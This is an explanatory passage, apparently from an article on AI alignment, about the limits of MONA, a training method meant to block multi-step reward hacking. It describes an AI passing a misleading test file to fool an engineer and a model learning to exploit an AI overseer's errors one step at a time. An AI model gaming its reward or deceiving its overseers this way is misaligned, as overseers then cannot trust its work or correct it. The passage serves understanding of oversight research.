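These experiments were small, and the researchers built each one to contain a hack that needed several steps. MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step. If a single misleading test file fools the engineer, the engineer approves it and training rewards it. The protection also disappears if the engineer waits to see how the controller performs before approving the tests, because the first step's reward then depends on the final result.

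The main drawback is that the AI can't learn long strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. An overseer who scored each move by human judgement might well have marked it down. The water utility would probably give up some savings in the same way, since its engineer would approve only steps that seemed sensible at the time. If a plan has 1,000 steps and each approval takes a minute, one attempt also needs almost 17 hours of an engineer's time. A large training run would therefore need an AI overseer, and the model could then learn to exploit that overseer's errors one step at a time.
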